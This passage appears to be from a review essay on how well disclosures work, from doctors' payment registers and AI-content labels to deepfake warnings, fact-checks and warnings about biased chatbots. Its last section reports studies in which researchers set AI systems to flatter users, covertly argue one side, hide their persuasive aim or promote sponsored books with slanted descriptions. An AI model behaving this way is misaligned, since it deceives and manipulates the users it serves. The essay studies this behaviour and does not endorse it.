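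The evidence here that stronger laws work better is thin, though the idea is plausible. Cheng and colleagues compared each state that had its own law with one similar state that didn't, and looked at how spending changed when the federal law arrived. Travel spending in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts, presumably because companies had already cut back in Massachusetts. But the same comparison for Minnesota gives a larger fall, about 51%, that only narrowly missed statistical significance. With one pair of states and four years of data in each comparison, chance could easily have decided which law appeared to work. Massachusetts also banned some gifts, so disclosure may not explain all of the difference.

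Lower payments help patients only if they lead to better treatment. Lexchin says there is no evidence that Open Payments has changed how doctors prescribe. That may be too pessimistic about disclosure laws in general. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which prescriptions fell after Massachusetts introduced its law, and in one study the reductions were concentrated among doctors who prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs. Other researchers found almost no change in Maine and West Virginia.

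Even the Massachusetts result is hard to interpret. As Deck and Tracy note, prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell for both brand-name and generic drugs. If payments had simply been pushing doctors towards expensive brands, generic prescriptions should have risen as doctors switched back. Prescription counts can't show whether doctors had been prescribing too many drugs of both kinds or whether some patients stopped getting drugs they needed.

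People other than patients also use the registers. Lexchin describes an analysis of the 92 US doctors who worked on the 2022 edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, all of whom were covered by Open Payments. It found that 55 had received industry money. Outsiders can use such records to check experts' own disclosures, which many leave incomplete. In a study of 270 US doctors who wrote treatment guidelines, 37% declared no conflict but had taken payments. Companies use the data too. Catherman reports that the analytics company Iqvia has advertised a service that uses Open Payments to show drug and device makers how their spending compares with their competitors'.

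Disclosure made advice more biased in the coin and house-price experiments, but researchers have much less evidence on whether real disclosure rules do the same. The share of participants declaring industry ties at a large ophthalmology meeting rose between 2008 and 2015 as the rules became stricter, and Lexchin suggests that disclosure may have made doctors feel freer to form such ties. But stricter rules would also lead people to report ties they had previously left out, so the increase is weak evidence for this. The fall in prescriptions in Massachusetts counts slightly against a large effect of this kind. Registers may also be less likely than disclosure in person to cause moral licensing, because the company files the report and the doctor doesn't have to tell the patient anything.

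## Labels on AI-made content and warnings about news sources

A company's payment to a doctor at least suggests which way the doctor's advice might lean. An AI-content label, a notice that AI made all or part of a text, image or video, gives the reader less information. If a leaflet about the new blood-pressure drug is labelled "AI-generated", the reader learns how it was made, but not who ordered it, what they wanted it to say or whether a pharmacist checked it. The drug's maker and a patients' charity could use the same model to write leaflets with opposite messages, and both would carry the same label.

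The label doesn't change the expected bias, B, in the correction formula, because readers learn nothing from it about the leaflet's slant. They might give the leaflet less weight if they think AI makes a lot of mistakes, or more if they think machines are impartial.

Other labels give more information. A source warning is a notice about who is behind a piece of content or how reliable that source is. A fact-checker's label goes further and gives a verdict on the content itself.

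### Persuasive messages with an AI label

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one side of a public policy question. According to the same team's brief for Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), they picked four subjects that are neither widely discussed nor very divisive, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The language model GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors.

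Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. The result was similar across political parties, age groups, and levels of education and experience with AI.

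This is probably because the label gave readers no reason to change their minds. An argument for paying college athletes is equally strong whoever wrote it, and any reader can see which side it is on. Inattention can't explain the result, because nearly everyone took in the label.

The label's wording may also have helped the messages persuade, since calling the model an "expert" endorses it and could offset any distrust of AI. A plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that labels will weaken AI persuasion, but it isn't clear that these readers needed protection, because the researchers had already removed the factual errors.

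In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers how far they agreed with 40 statements about men and women. Half came from Google's autocomplete function and expressed stereotypes, such as "Men suppress their feelings". People had written the other half, which described well-established facts, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. In one version of the questionnaire, participants learned that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones.

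That information didn't change participants' median agreement with the stereotypes, which stayed at 3 on a five-point scale. Even when they knew nothing about the source, participants agreed less with the stereotypes than with the factual statements, so they were judging the content for themselves. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The notice was also very vague, because it didn't identify which statements were AI-made.

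### Why labelled headlines lose credibility

An AI label can matter more when people have little else to judge by. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines in the style of Facebook posts, with no outlet named. Half were true and half were false. Journalists or other people had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the full articles.

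Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy rating by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. By comparison, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones when there were no labels. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and it also occurred when the researchers deliberately mislabelled human-written headlines as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the human ones.

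To explore why, the second experiment gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw any headlines. Each read one of three: AI had improved the style of a journalist's article, AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label reduced credibility only when participants read the third definition or none. Without a definition, people evidently assumed that nobody had supervised the AI. Altay and Gilardi point out that major news organisations mostly use AI in other ways.

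A clearer label could fix that misunderstanding, but it would benefit a propagandist's false article as much as a journalist's accurate one if both had been polished with AI. Knowing exactly how much of a text came from a machine doesn't help a reader decide whether it is true.

Labeling text as AI-made doesn't seem to make readers more alert to slant. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on a random sample of the British public. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy, but the effect didn't differ significantly between a one-sided text and a balanced one. If the label had prompted readers to look for bias, it should have lowered the perceived accuracy of the one-sided text more.

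In one experiment, labelling posts as AI-generated made people worse at telling true from false. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote four of the posts from an official site's debunking articles and four from the rumours those articles debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top that read, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

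Lin and Zhang found that the notice lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, the opposite of what they had expected. On a five-point scale, it lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points, and their coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points. People still believed the true posts more, but the gap shrank by around 0.9 points.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made readers think of AI as objective and competent but cold. The impression of objectivity and competence would help a false claim that sounds factual, while the impression of coldness would hurt a true post that relies on good explanation. They also note that Chinese public discussion of AI is relatively optimistic. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down labelled true posts more, and among the food posts, the label raised their ratings of rumours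 less.

A simpler possibility is that the notice drew attention away from the content or made people less sure of their own judgment. Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that a test group found credible and false posts that it found doubtful, so either effect would move ratings of both kinds towards the middle of the scale. This would produce the same pattern even if no one thought AI was objective.

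Either way, the experiment is an outlier. As Lin and Zhang say, most earlier research found that such labels reduce the credibility of true and false content alike. Their experiment used only eight posts on two topics, and participants knew in advance that some posts would be wrong, which already put them on guard. I would want to see it repeated with other posts before concluding that labels commonly help misinformation. Even the more typical result, where true and false content lose about equal credibility, means that labels do little to help people tell the two apart.

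### Deepfakes that influence people who know they are fake

Pictures and videos differ from text because how they were made can determine whether they are evidence at all. A photograph of an arrest is convincing because a camera had to be there, and that reason disappears if AI generated the picture. An AI label should therefore be much more useful on a realistic video than on an essay, and people should be able to disregard the labeled video completely.

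*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found that many people are still influenced by a deepfake after being warned that it is fake. A deepfake is a realistic fake video that appears to show someone doing or saying something they never did. In two of the three experiments, Americans watched an invented local official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched an invented vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants saw a deepfake, and others saw a video of an actor performing the same script, which stood in for a real video.

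Before watching the video, some people read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Clark and Lewandowsky then asked participants whether the person in the video was guilty and why.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
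| Official, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real | 83% | not tested | 79% |

*Share of people who judged the person guilty because of what the video showed, from Clark and Lewandowsky's second and third experiments. Each group had between 34 and 60 people.*

When background noise covered the official's confession, only 10% judged him guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect, because in each experiment 45% to 54% of the people who had seen a warning and said the video was fake still relied on the video to find the person guilty.

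Wrongly warning people that the official's real video confession was fake cut the share who relied on it from 90% to 66%. People were right to take the warning seriously, but a guilty official could exploit that by calling a real video a deepfake.

The general warning didn't make people more likely to think that the video was fake, but it made them less sure that the official was guilty, whether the video was real or not. The correction formula predicts this kind of undirected discounting. The drop looks larger for the deepfake, but the groups were too small to show that the difference was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may breed cynicism about all video.

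The main objection to these experiments is that participants were judging a fictional man, John Carter, and had almost nothing to go on except the video. Some may have treated the video as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer although the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic story in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants first read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. Most then saw a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen the politician driving. A warning before the video said that someone had flagged it as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false".

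People who saw the warning were less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation filled a gap in readers' understanding of the crash. Someone must have been driving, and readers told to disregard the politician's name may return to it because they have no other suspect. If so, the same warning should work better with evidence about who was really driving.

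In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also tried to discredit the woman in the video. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. People believed the accusation less when she was introduced as the socialite, but the warning had a bigger effect when she was introduced as the doctor, perhaps because people found the accusation more credible to begin with. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's influence.

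Deepfakes can damage reputations as well as mislead people about particular events. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on research in which fake clips reduced support for political candidates even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage.

### Telling people that something is false

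A label can also state the conclusion readers should reach. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, marking false headlines as false lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for an AI label, so participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels on images. The researchers showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with a misleading AI-generated picture that had circulated online. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted the police officers arresting him, and another that Joe Biden had become a Buddhist. After some unrelated questions, participants said whether they believed the claim.

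In the first of two experiments, labeling the image as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A label saying that fact-checkers had found the post false reduced it by 0.23, and labeling the image as manipulated reduced it by 0.27. Only the difference between the "manipulated" and "AI-generated" labels was statistically clear. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

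All of these effects are small. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, even though they saw only one post. In a busy feed, more people would presumably miss it.

The labels differed more in their effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. The AI label had no detectable effect on either, while the other three labels in the first experiment reduced both. Someone who finds a picture of the president as a Buddhist monk funny might share it even knowing that AI made it.

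Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. In practice, AI labels also appear on harmless illustrations and on pictures that accompany true stories, where a drop in belief would be a mistake. Labels that mark content as false avoid this problem if the fact-checkers are right, because they appear only on content that people should disbelieve. Readers also don't have to estimate the size of a bias.

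The people who most need fact-checkers' warning labels may not trust the fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024) tested whether this matters in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, which combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. People judged true and false news posts, and some of them saw warning labels on most of the false ones.

According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced belief by 12.9%, about half the average reduction, and willingness to share by 16.7%.

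This is more encouraging than the doctor's disclosure, which sometimes made people follow bad advice more. Someone who sees a "false" label doesn't have to work out what it implies or worry about offending anyone. Even a person who partly distrusts fact-checkers can treat the label as weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

Maldita.es, a fact-checking organisation with an interest in the question, also cites figures from Meta. At least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post changed their minds when warned that a fact-checker had found it untrue. In Spain the figure was 59%. These numbers come from real behaviour, but they probably exaggerate the effect of the warning. Some people would have abandoned the post after any interrupting message, and Meta's figures include no comparison group to show how many.

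Who gives the verdict may also matter, though *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes mixed evidence. In one experiment, by Waheeb Yaqub and others, fact-checkers' labels did more to discourage people from sharing false stories than warnings attributed to news media, the public or AI.

Giving reasons seems to help too. *Community notes* are short explanations that ordinary users of a platform write about misleading posts. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different kinds of fact-check on a scale from 0 to 1. Notes that explained what was wrong with a post scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for an unexplained flag from experts and 0.57 for an unexplained flag from the community. The increase was significant among Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's supporters combined, though Biden's supporters responded more. These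 ratings measure trust in the notes, so they don't show that readers judged the posts any better.

The platforms that attach labels have their own conflict of interest. MIT IDE's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) observes that social media sites are businesses and that misinformation brings them traffic. Creators can also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under European law, cites evidence that labelled posts can attract less engagement.

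### Ratings, owners and political lean

Fact-checkers can't examine every article, so some companies rate whole outlets instead. One of them, NewsGuard, offers a browser extension that puts a coloured shield next to links in search results and social media feeds. The shield is green if the outlet is generally reliable and red if it isn't.

The shield summarises a score out of 100. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* lists the nine criteria behind it. An outlet gets up to 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. It gets 7.5 for disclosing who owns and finances it, and 5 for revealing who is in charge and any conflicts of interest. An outlet that scores 60 or more counts as reliable.

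None of NewsGuard's nine criteria is about political balance. CNN and Fox News both had green shields in 2020, although few people would say they lean the same way. A reader who trusts the shield learns that an outlet probably didn't invent a story, but not which facts it was inclined to leave out.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the shields in people's own browsers from May to July 2020. They offered a random part of their sample an incentive to install the extension. A total of 3,337 people completed surveys at the start and about three weeks later, and 968 of them also let the researchers record which news sites they visited. Most people who received the offer installed the extension, and 80% still had it working at the end.

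The shields made no measurable difference on average. People with the extension didn't visit fewer unreliable sites or a greater number of reliable ones, and they trusted the news media no more or less than before. They were also just as likely to believe popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.09 standard deviations in browsing and 0.07 in the survey answers, so any average effect was very small.

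This result is weaker evidence about the quality of the ratings than it might seem, because a warning can't steer people away from sites they don't visit. More than 65% of the people whose browsing the researchers recorded hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average reliability score of the news they read was already 87.6.

The tenth of participants who read the least reliable news did seem to benefit. The average score of what they read rose by 5.4% while they had the shields, and was 8.6% higher in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. The improvement outlasted the shields, which suggests that people had learned which outlets to avoid. But the group had fewer than 100 people, some of whom never got the extension, and Aslett and colleagues looked at it only after the planned analysis had found nothing. The result is promising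 but needs a larger trial among people who read a lot of unreliable news.

A label can also name an outlet's owner. Some platforms have marked accounts that belong to state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT. These labels are more like a doctor's disclosure of a conflict of interest than AI labels are, because the reader may know what the owner wants. Readers who learn that a government owns a channel can guess how it will slant coverage of that government's wars. The label does little to help them judge the channel's weather forecast, and it doesn't help readers who know nothing about the country.

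The most direct option is to label a news item with its political bias. *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* discusses visual tags that do this, and suggests that they could help readers to be sceptical without much effort. Such a tag is a directional disclosure, so it helps only if the article actually has the stated bias, and someone has to judge that fairly.

| What the label states | What the reader still has to work out | Effect on belief |
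|---|---|---|
| AI made the content | Whether it is true, and which way it leans | None on persuasion in Gallegos and colleagues; a small fall for true and false headlines alike in Altay and Gilardi |
| The outlet's general reliability | Whether this story is true, and which way it leans | No average change in Aslett and colleagues |
| The outlet's owner or political lean | How strong the bias is, and whether it affects this story | These experiments didn't test it |
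| The claim is false | Whether to trust the fact-checker | Belief in false posts fell by 27.6% in Martel and Rand |

Part of the difference between the rows comes from study design. Martel and Rand's participants judged posts with the label right beside them, while Aslett and colleagues asked about claims that people might never have seen next to a shield. Altay and Gilardi's comparison is fairer because it tested both kinds of label on the same headlines in one experiment, and the label that gave a verdict still had more than three times the effect of the other.

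### What people infer when there is no label

Labeling only some content may also affect how people see the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) worried that people would take a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the story and found it true.

They showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational reader would do this to some extent. Suppose that 50 out of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine 40% of them at random and never make a mistake. They find and label 20 false ones. Of the 80 headlines without a label, 50 are true, so a reader should now think an unlabelled headline has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. This makes the 30 unchecked false headlines more credible too.

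A missing label won't much mislead a reader who knows how few headlines fact-checkers examine. If half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers examine only two, labelling the one that is false, the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The effect becomes a serious problem when people overestimate how much has been checked.

Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw six of the false headlines labelled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook was using at the time. Compared with participants who saw no labels, they believed the labelled headlines somewhat less and the unlabelled ones somewhat more.

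In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now a much more visible "FALSE", and it made people less willing to share labelled headlines and more willing to share unlabelled ones. Many participants also said they thought someone had verified the headlines without a warning, and the effect is dangerous because people overestimate checking in this way.

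Under the mathematical model, labelling true headlines as well as false ones would remedy this. If fact-checkers in the earlier example labelled all 40 headlines they examined, 20 true and 20 false, then 30 true and 30 false headlines would remain unlabelled. A missing label would then mean only that nobody had checked the headline, and the chance that it was true would return to 50%. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" labels to some headlines, people stopped giving unlabelled ones extra credit and became slightly less willing to share them than the comparison group was.

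Later research has been less consistent. Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on only half of the AI-written headlines and found no significant change in how people rated the unlabeled half. However, *Drowning in AI Slop* cites recent studies in which AI labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that a fake photograph with no label may likewise look more authentic once people get used to seeing labels on fakes. Their experiments couldn't test this because each person saw only one post.

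Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make people more sceptical in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* describes experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and media coverage of misinformation, all of which can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* raises a similar concern about Google's banners above unreliable search results. In the hit-and-run experiments, people who read the deepfake warning also trusted the voiceover less, although the warning was only about the video.

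Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how specific the label is. A "false" tag on one headline encourages people to think that the headlines around it have been checked, while a general warning about misinformation gives them a reason to distrust the whole page. Labelling true items as well as false ones addresses the first problem but takes far more work, because fact-checkers would have to confirm ordinary news as well as debunk rumours. The equivalent for AI content would be a reliable mark on photographs that came from a camera, although someone could still put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

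## Warning users that a chatbot or writing assistant may be biased

A reader can look at a labelled headline and decide whether to believe it. Someone who writes with or talks to an AI assistant helps produce the text, and the assistant can adapt to what they say. There may be no single moment when the user stops and decides how much to discount the assistant's output.

### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

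*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had set it to argue for one side without telling them. Their posts and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the assistant's side.

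Several of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some of them had an assistant that favoured the tests and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept as they wrote. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list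 before writing, which had a weaker effect.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, and weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some people who used the biased assistant got a warning before they started, and others got a debriefing right after they finished. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers had expected the warning to work, because participants in the first experiment had mostly failed to notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

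Accounts of the warning differ. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people to be careful because the AI would be biased (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Science News compares the warning to the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The difference matters because a warning about bias gives people a reason to look for missing arguments, whereas a notice about mistakes prompts them to check facts. One of the assistant's suggestions was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer could confirm that the ban exists and still not notice that the assistant gave arguments for only one side.

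In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people write with AI assistants. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often hadn't worked out their own ideas before the first suggestion appeared, and they judged the suggestion, then built on it. Topics from the suggestions tended to turn up in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. A writer who has been warned about bias might therefore reject a biased sentence but still write about the topic it raised.

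### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people each send a chatbot eight messages about a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

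Everyone talked to the same chatbot. One group saw no banner, while the other three saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The first banner said, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also said that this had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

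The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and lowered trust in its performance and ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 each. They also made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But people who saw these warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner.

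The evidence that the warnings did not reduce the chatbot's influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. They can't rule that out for this measure, because the margins of error allow improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The result for making amends is firmer for the longest warning, where the data rule out an improvement above 0.09, but not for the shorter one.

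The experiment also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so its results don't show how much influence the warnings could have removed. Earlier studies found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than chatbots that didn't flatter.

### A chatbot that argues for one side

A short warning reduced a language model's influence on people's political views in two experiments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked 3,208 Americans for their views and then had them talk to a language model that tried to change those views. The model argued against the person's starting position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models' responses "aren't always accurate or balanced". It added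 that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they might present only one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. People who had read the warning ended up 1.8 points less favourable to the model's side than the others, on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The same warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. For a third group, who also read that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular statement, the reduction was 3.5 points.

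Pooling all their data, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%), or about 2 points out of 100.

It is more certain that the warning reduced persuasion than that it halved it. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and a 2-point reduction is only about a quarter of that. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, but the share removed clearly depends on how one combines the results. Some of the 8.4 points also wasn't persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the model always pushed those people towards the middle. The warning may therefore have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw figures imply.

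Telling people the direction of the bias had no detectable additional effect, which is surprising because knowing the direction should, in theory, let them correct for it much better. One possible reason is that users can work out which side a chatbot is on from its first message or two. The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points.

General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 after the warnings, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings affected persuasion specifically and didn't put people off AI altogether. That is encouraging, but the experiments can't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones, because the political questions had no agreed right answer.

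In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared telling people that a chatbot is AI with also telling them what it is trying to do. They had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier study had found AI to be fairly persuasive on them. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds before the conversation and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. For the third group, the card also said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including one to hide its aim.

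| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 points |
| That notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

*Results from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

The AI notice failed although nearly everyone remembered it. Participants learned almost nothing new from it, since 98% to 99% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. The experiment finished just before 2 August 2026, when an EU rule took effect requiring providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. On this evidence, the rule won't make a persuasive chatbot much less persuasive, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

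People who learned the chatbot's aim looked harder for flaws in its arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also sent slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so they didn't simply leave early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the fuller disclosure was effective. Reading that a chatbot has been instructed to conceal its purpose might make people warier than learning the purpose itself, and few real companies would voluntarily disclose such an instruction.

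### A shopping assistant with sponsors

Knowing what a chatbot was trying to do helped people much less when they were choosing a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants picked an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

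Another group learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points could be due to chance. Even the largest drop that fits the data, around 12 points, would be about a third of the chatbot's effect. Salvi and colleagues tested the two groups in separate studies a few weeks apart, so the comparison isn't perfect.

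The disclosure did make people better at identifying which books the chatbot had promoted, raising their average accuracy score from 17.9% to 35.1%. That score is still low, given that the books were labelled. The chatbot also sometimes described sponsorship as a mark of quality, much as readers of the flat-decorating blog seemed to assume that a company would pay only an expert.

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the chatbot described the other books flatly and added caveats about them, so people chose based on distorted information. After the experiment, the researchers explained everything and let people swap their book for $1. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the labels all along,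 so the labels had apparently left out some of what they wanted to know.

### Why some warnings worked and others didn't

| Study | What the AI did | What people learned | Change in its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested phrases for one side | The assistant may be biased | No reduction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told users they had acted reasonably | It may agree with them when they are wrong | No clear reduction |
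| Salvi and colleagues | Promoted sponsored books | It promotes some books, and which ones | Small reduction, possibly chance |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued politics, mostly against the user's view | AI may be wrong, one-sided or trying to persuade | Cut by about half |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | Its aim, position and instructions | Cut by about half |

One explanation is that people can resist an argument they can see, but not ideas they absorb while writing. The writing logs fit this, as does the weaker effect of the printed list in the first autocomplete experiment. But nobody has tested the same warning with both kinds of tool, so it remains a conjecture. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't show why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily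 afterwards. The team wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside each biased suggestion.

Flattery may be hard to discount because it works through feelings. In the experiment on personal conflicts, the warnings changed how people judged the chatbot but not how much they felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite older research by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery affected people who knew it was insincere. In another study they cite, by Marvel and Ju, warnings didn't stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions, so a political topic isn't enough to make a warning work. No experiment has yet tested the role of feelings directly by varying how understood people feel while keeping the chatbot's advice the same.

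A simpler possibility is that a warning's effect depends on what people already think. Research on forewarning found that warned people tend to fall back on their existing opinion. That protects them from a chatbot biased against that opinion, but not from one biased towards it, because the chatbot reinforces the opinion they fall back on.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested part of this. They found no sign that the effect of their disclosure depended on whether people initially supported the policy, although their results on this question concern anger and counterarguing more than opinions. Their chatbot also pushed supporters to agree even more strongly, which is somewhat like flattery, but it did so with evidence about a policy rather than approval of the person. A better test would give the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them and to people whose chatbot doesn't.

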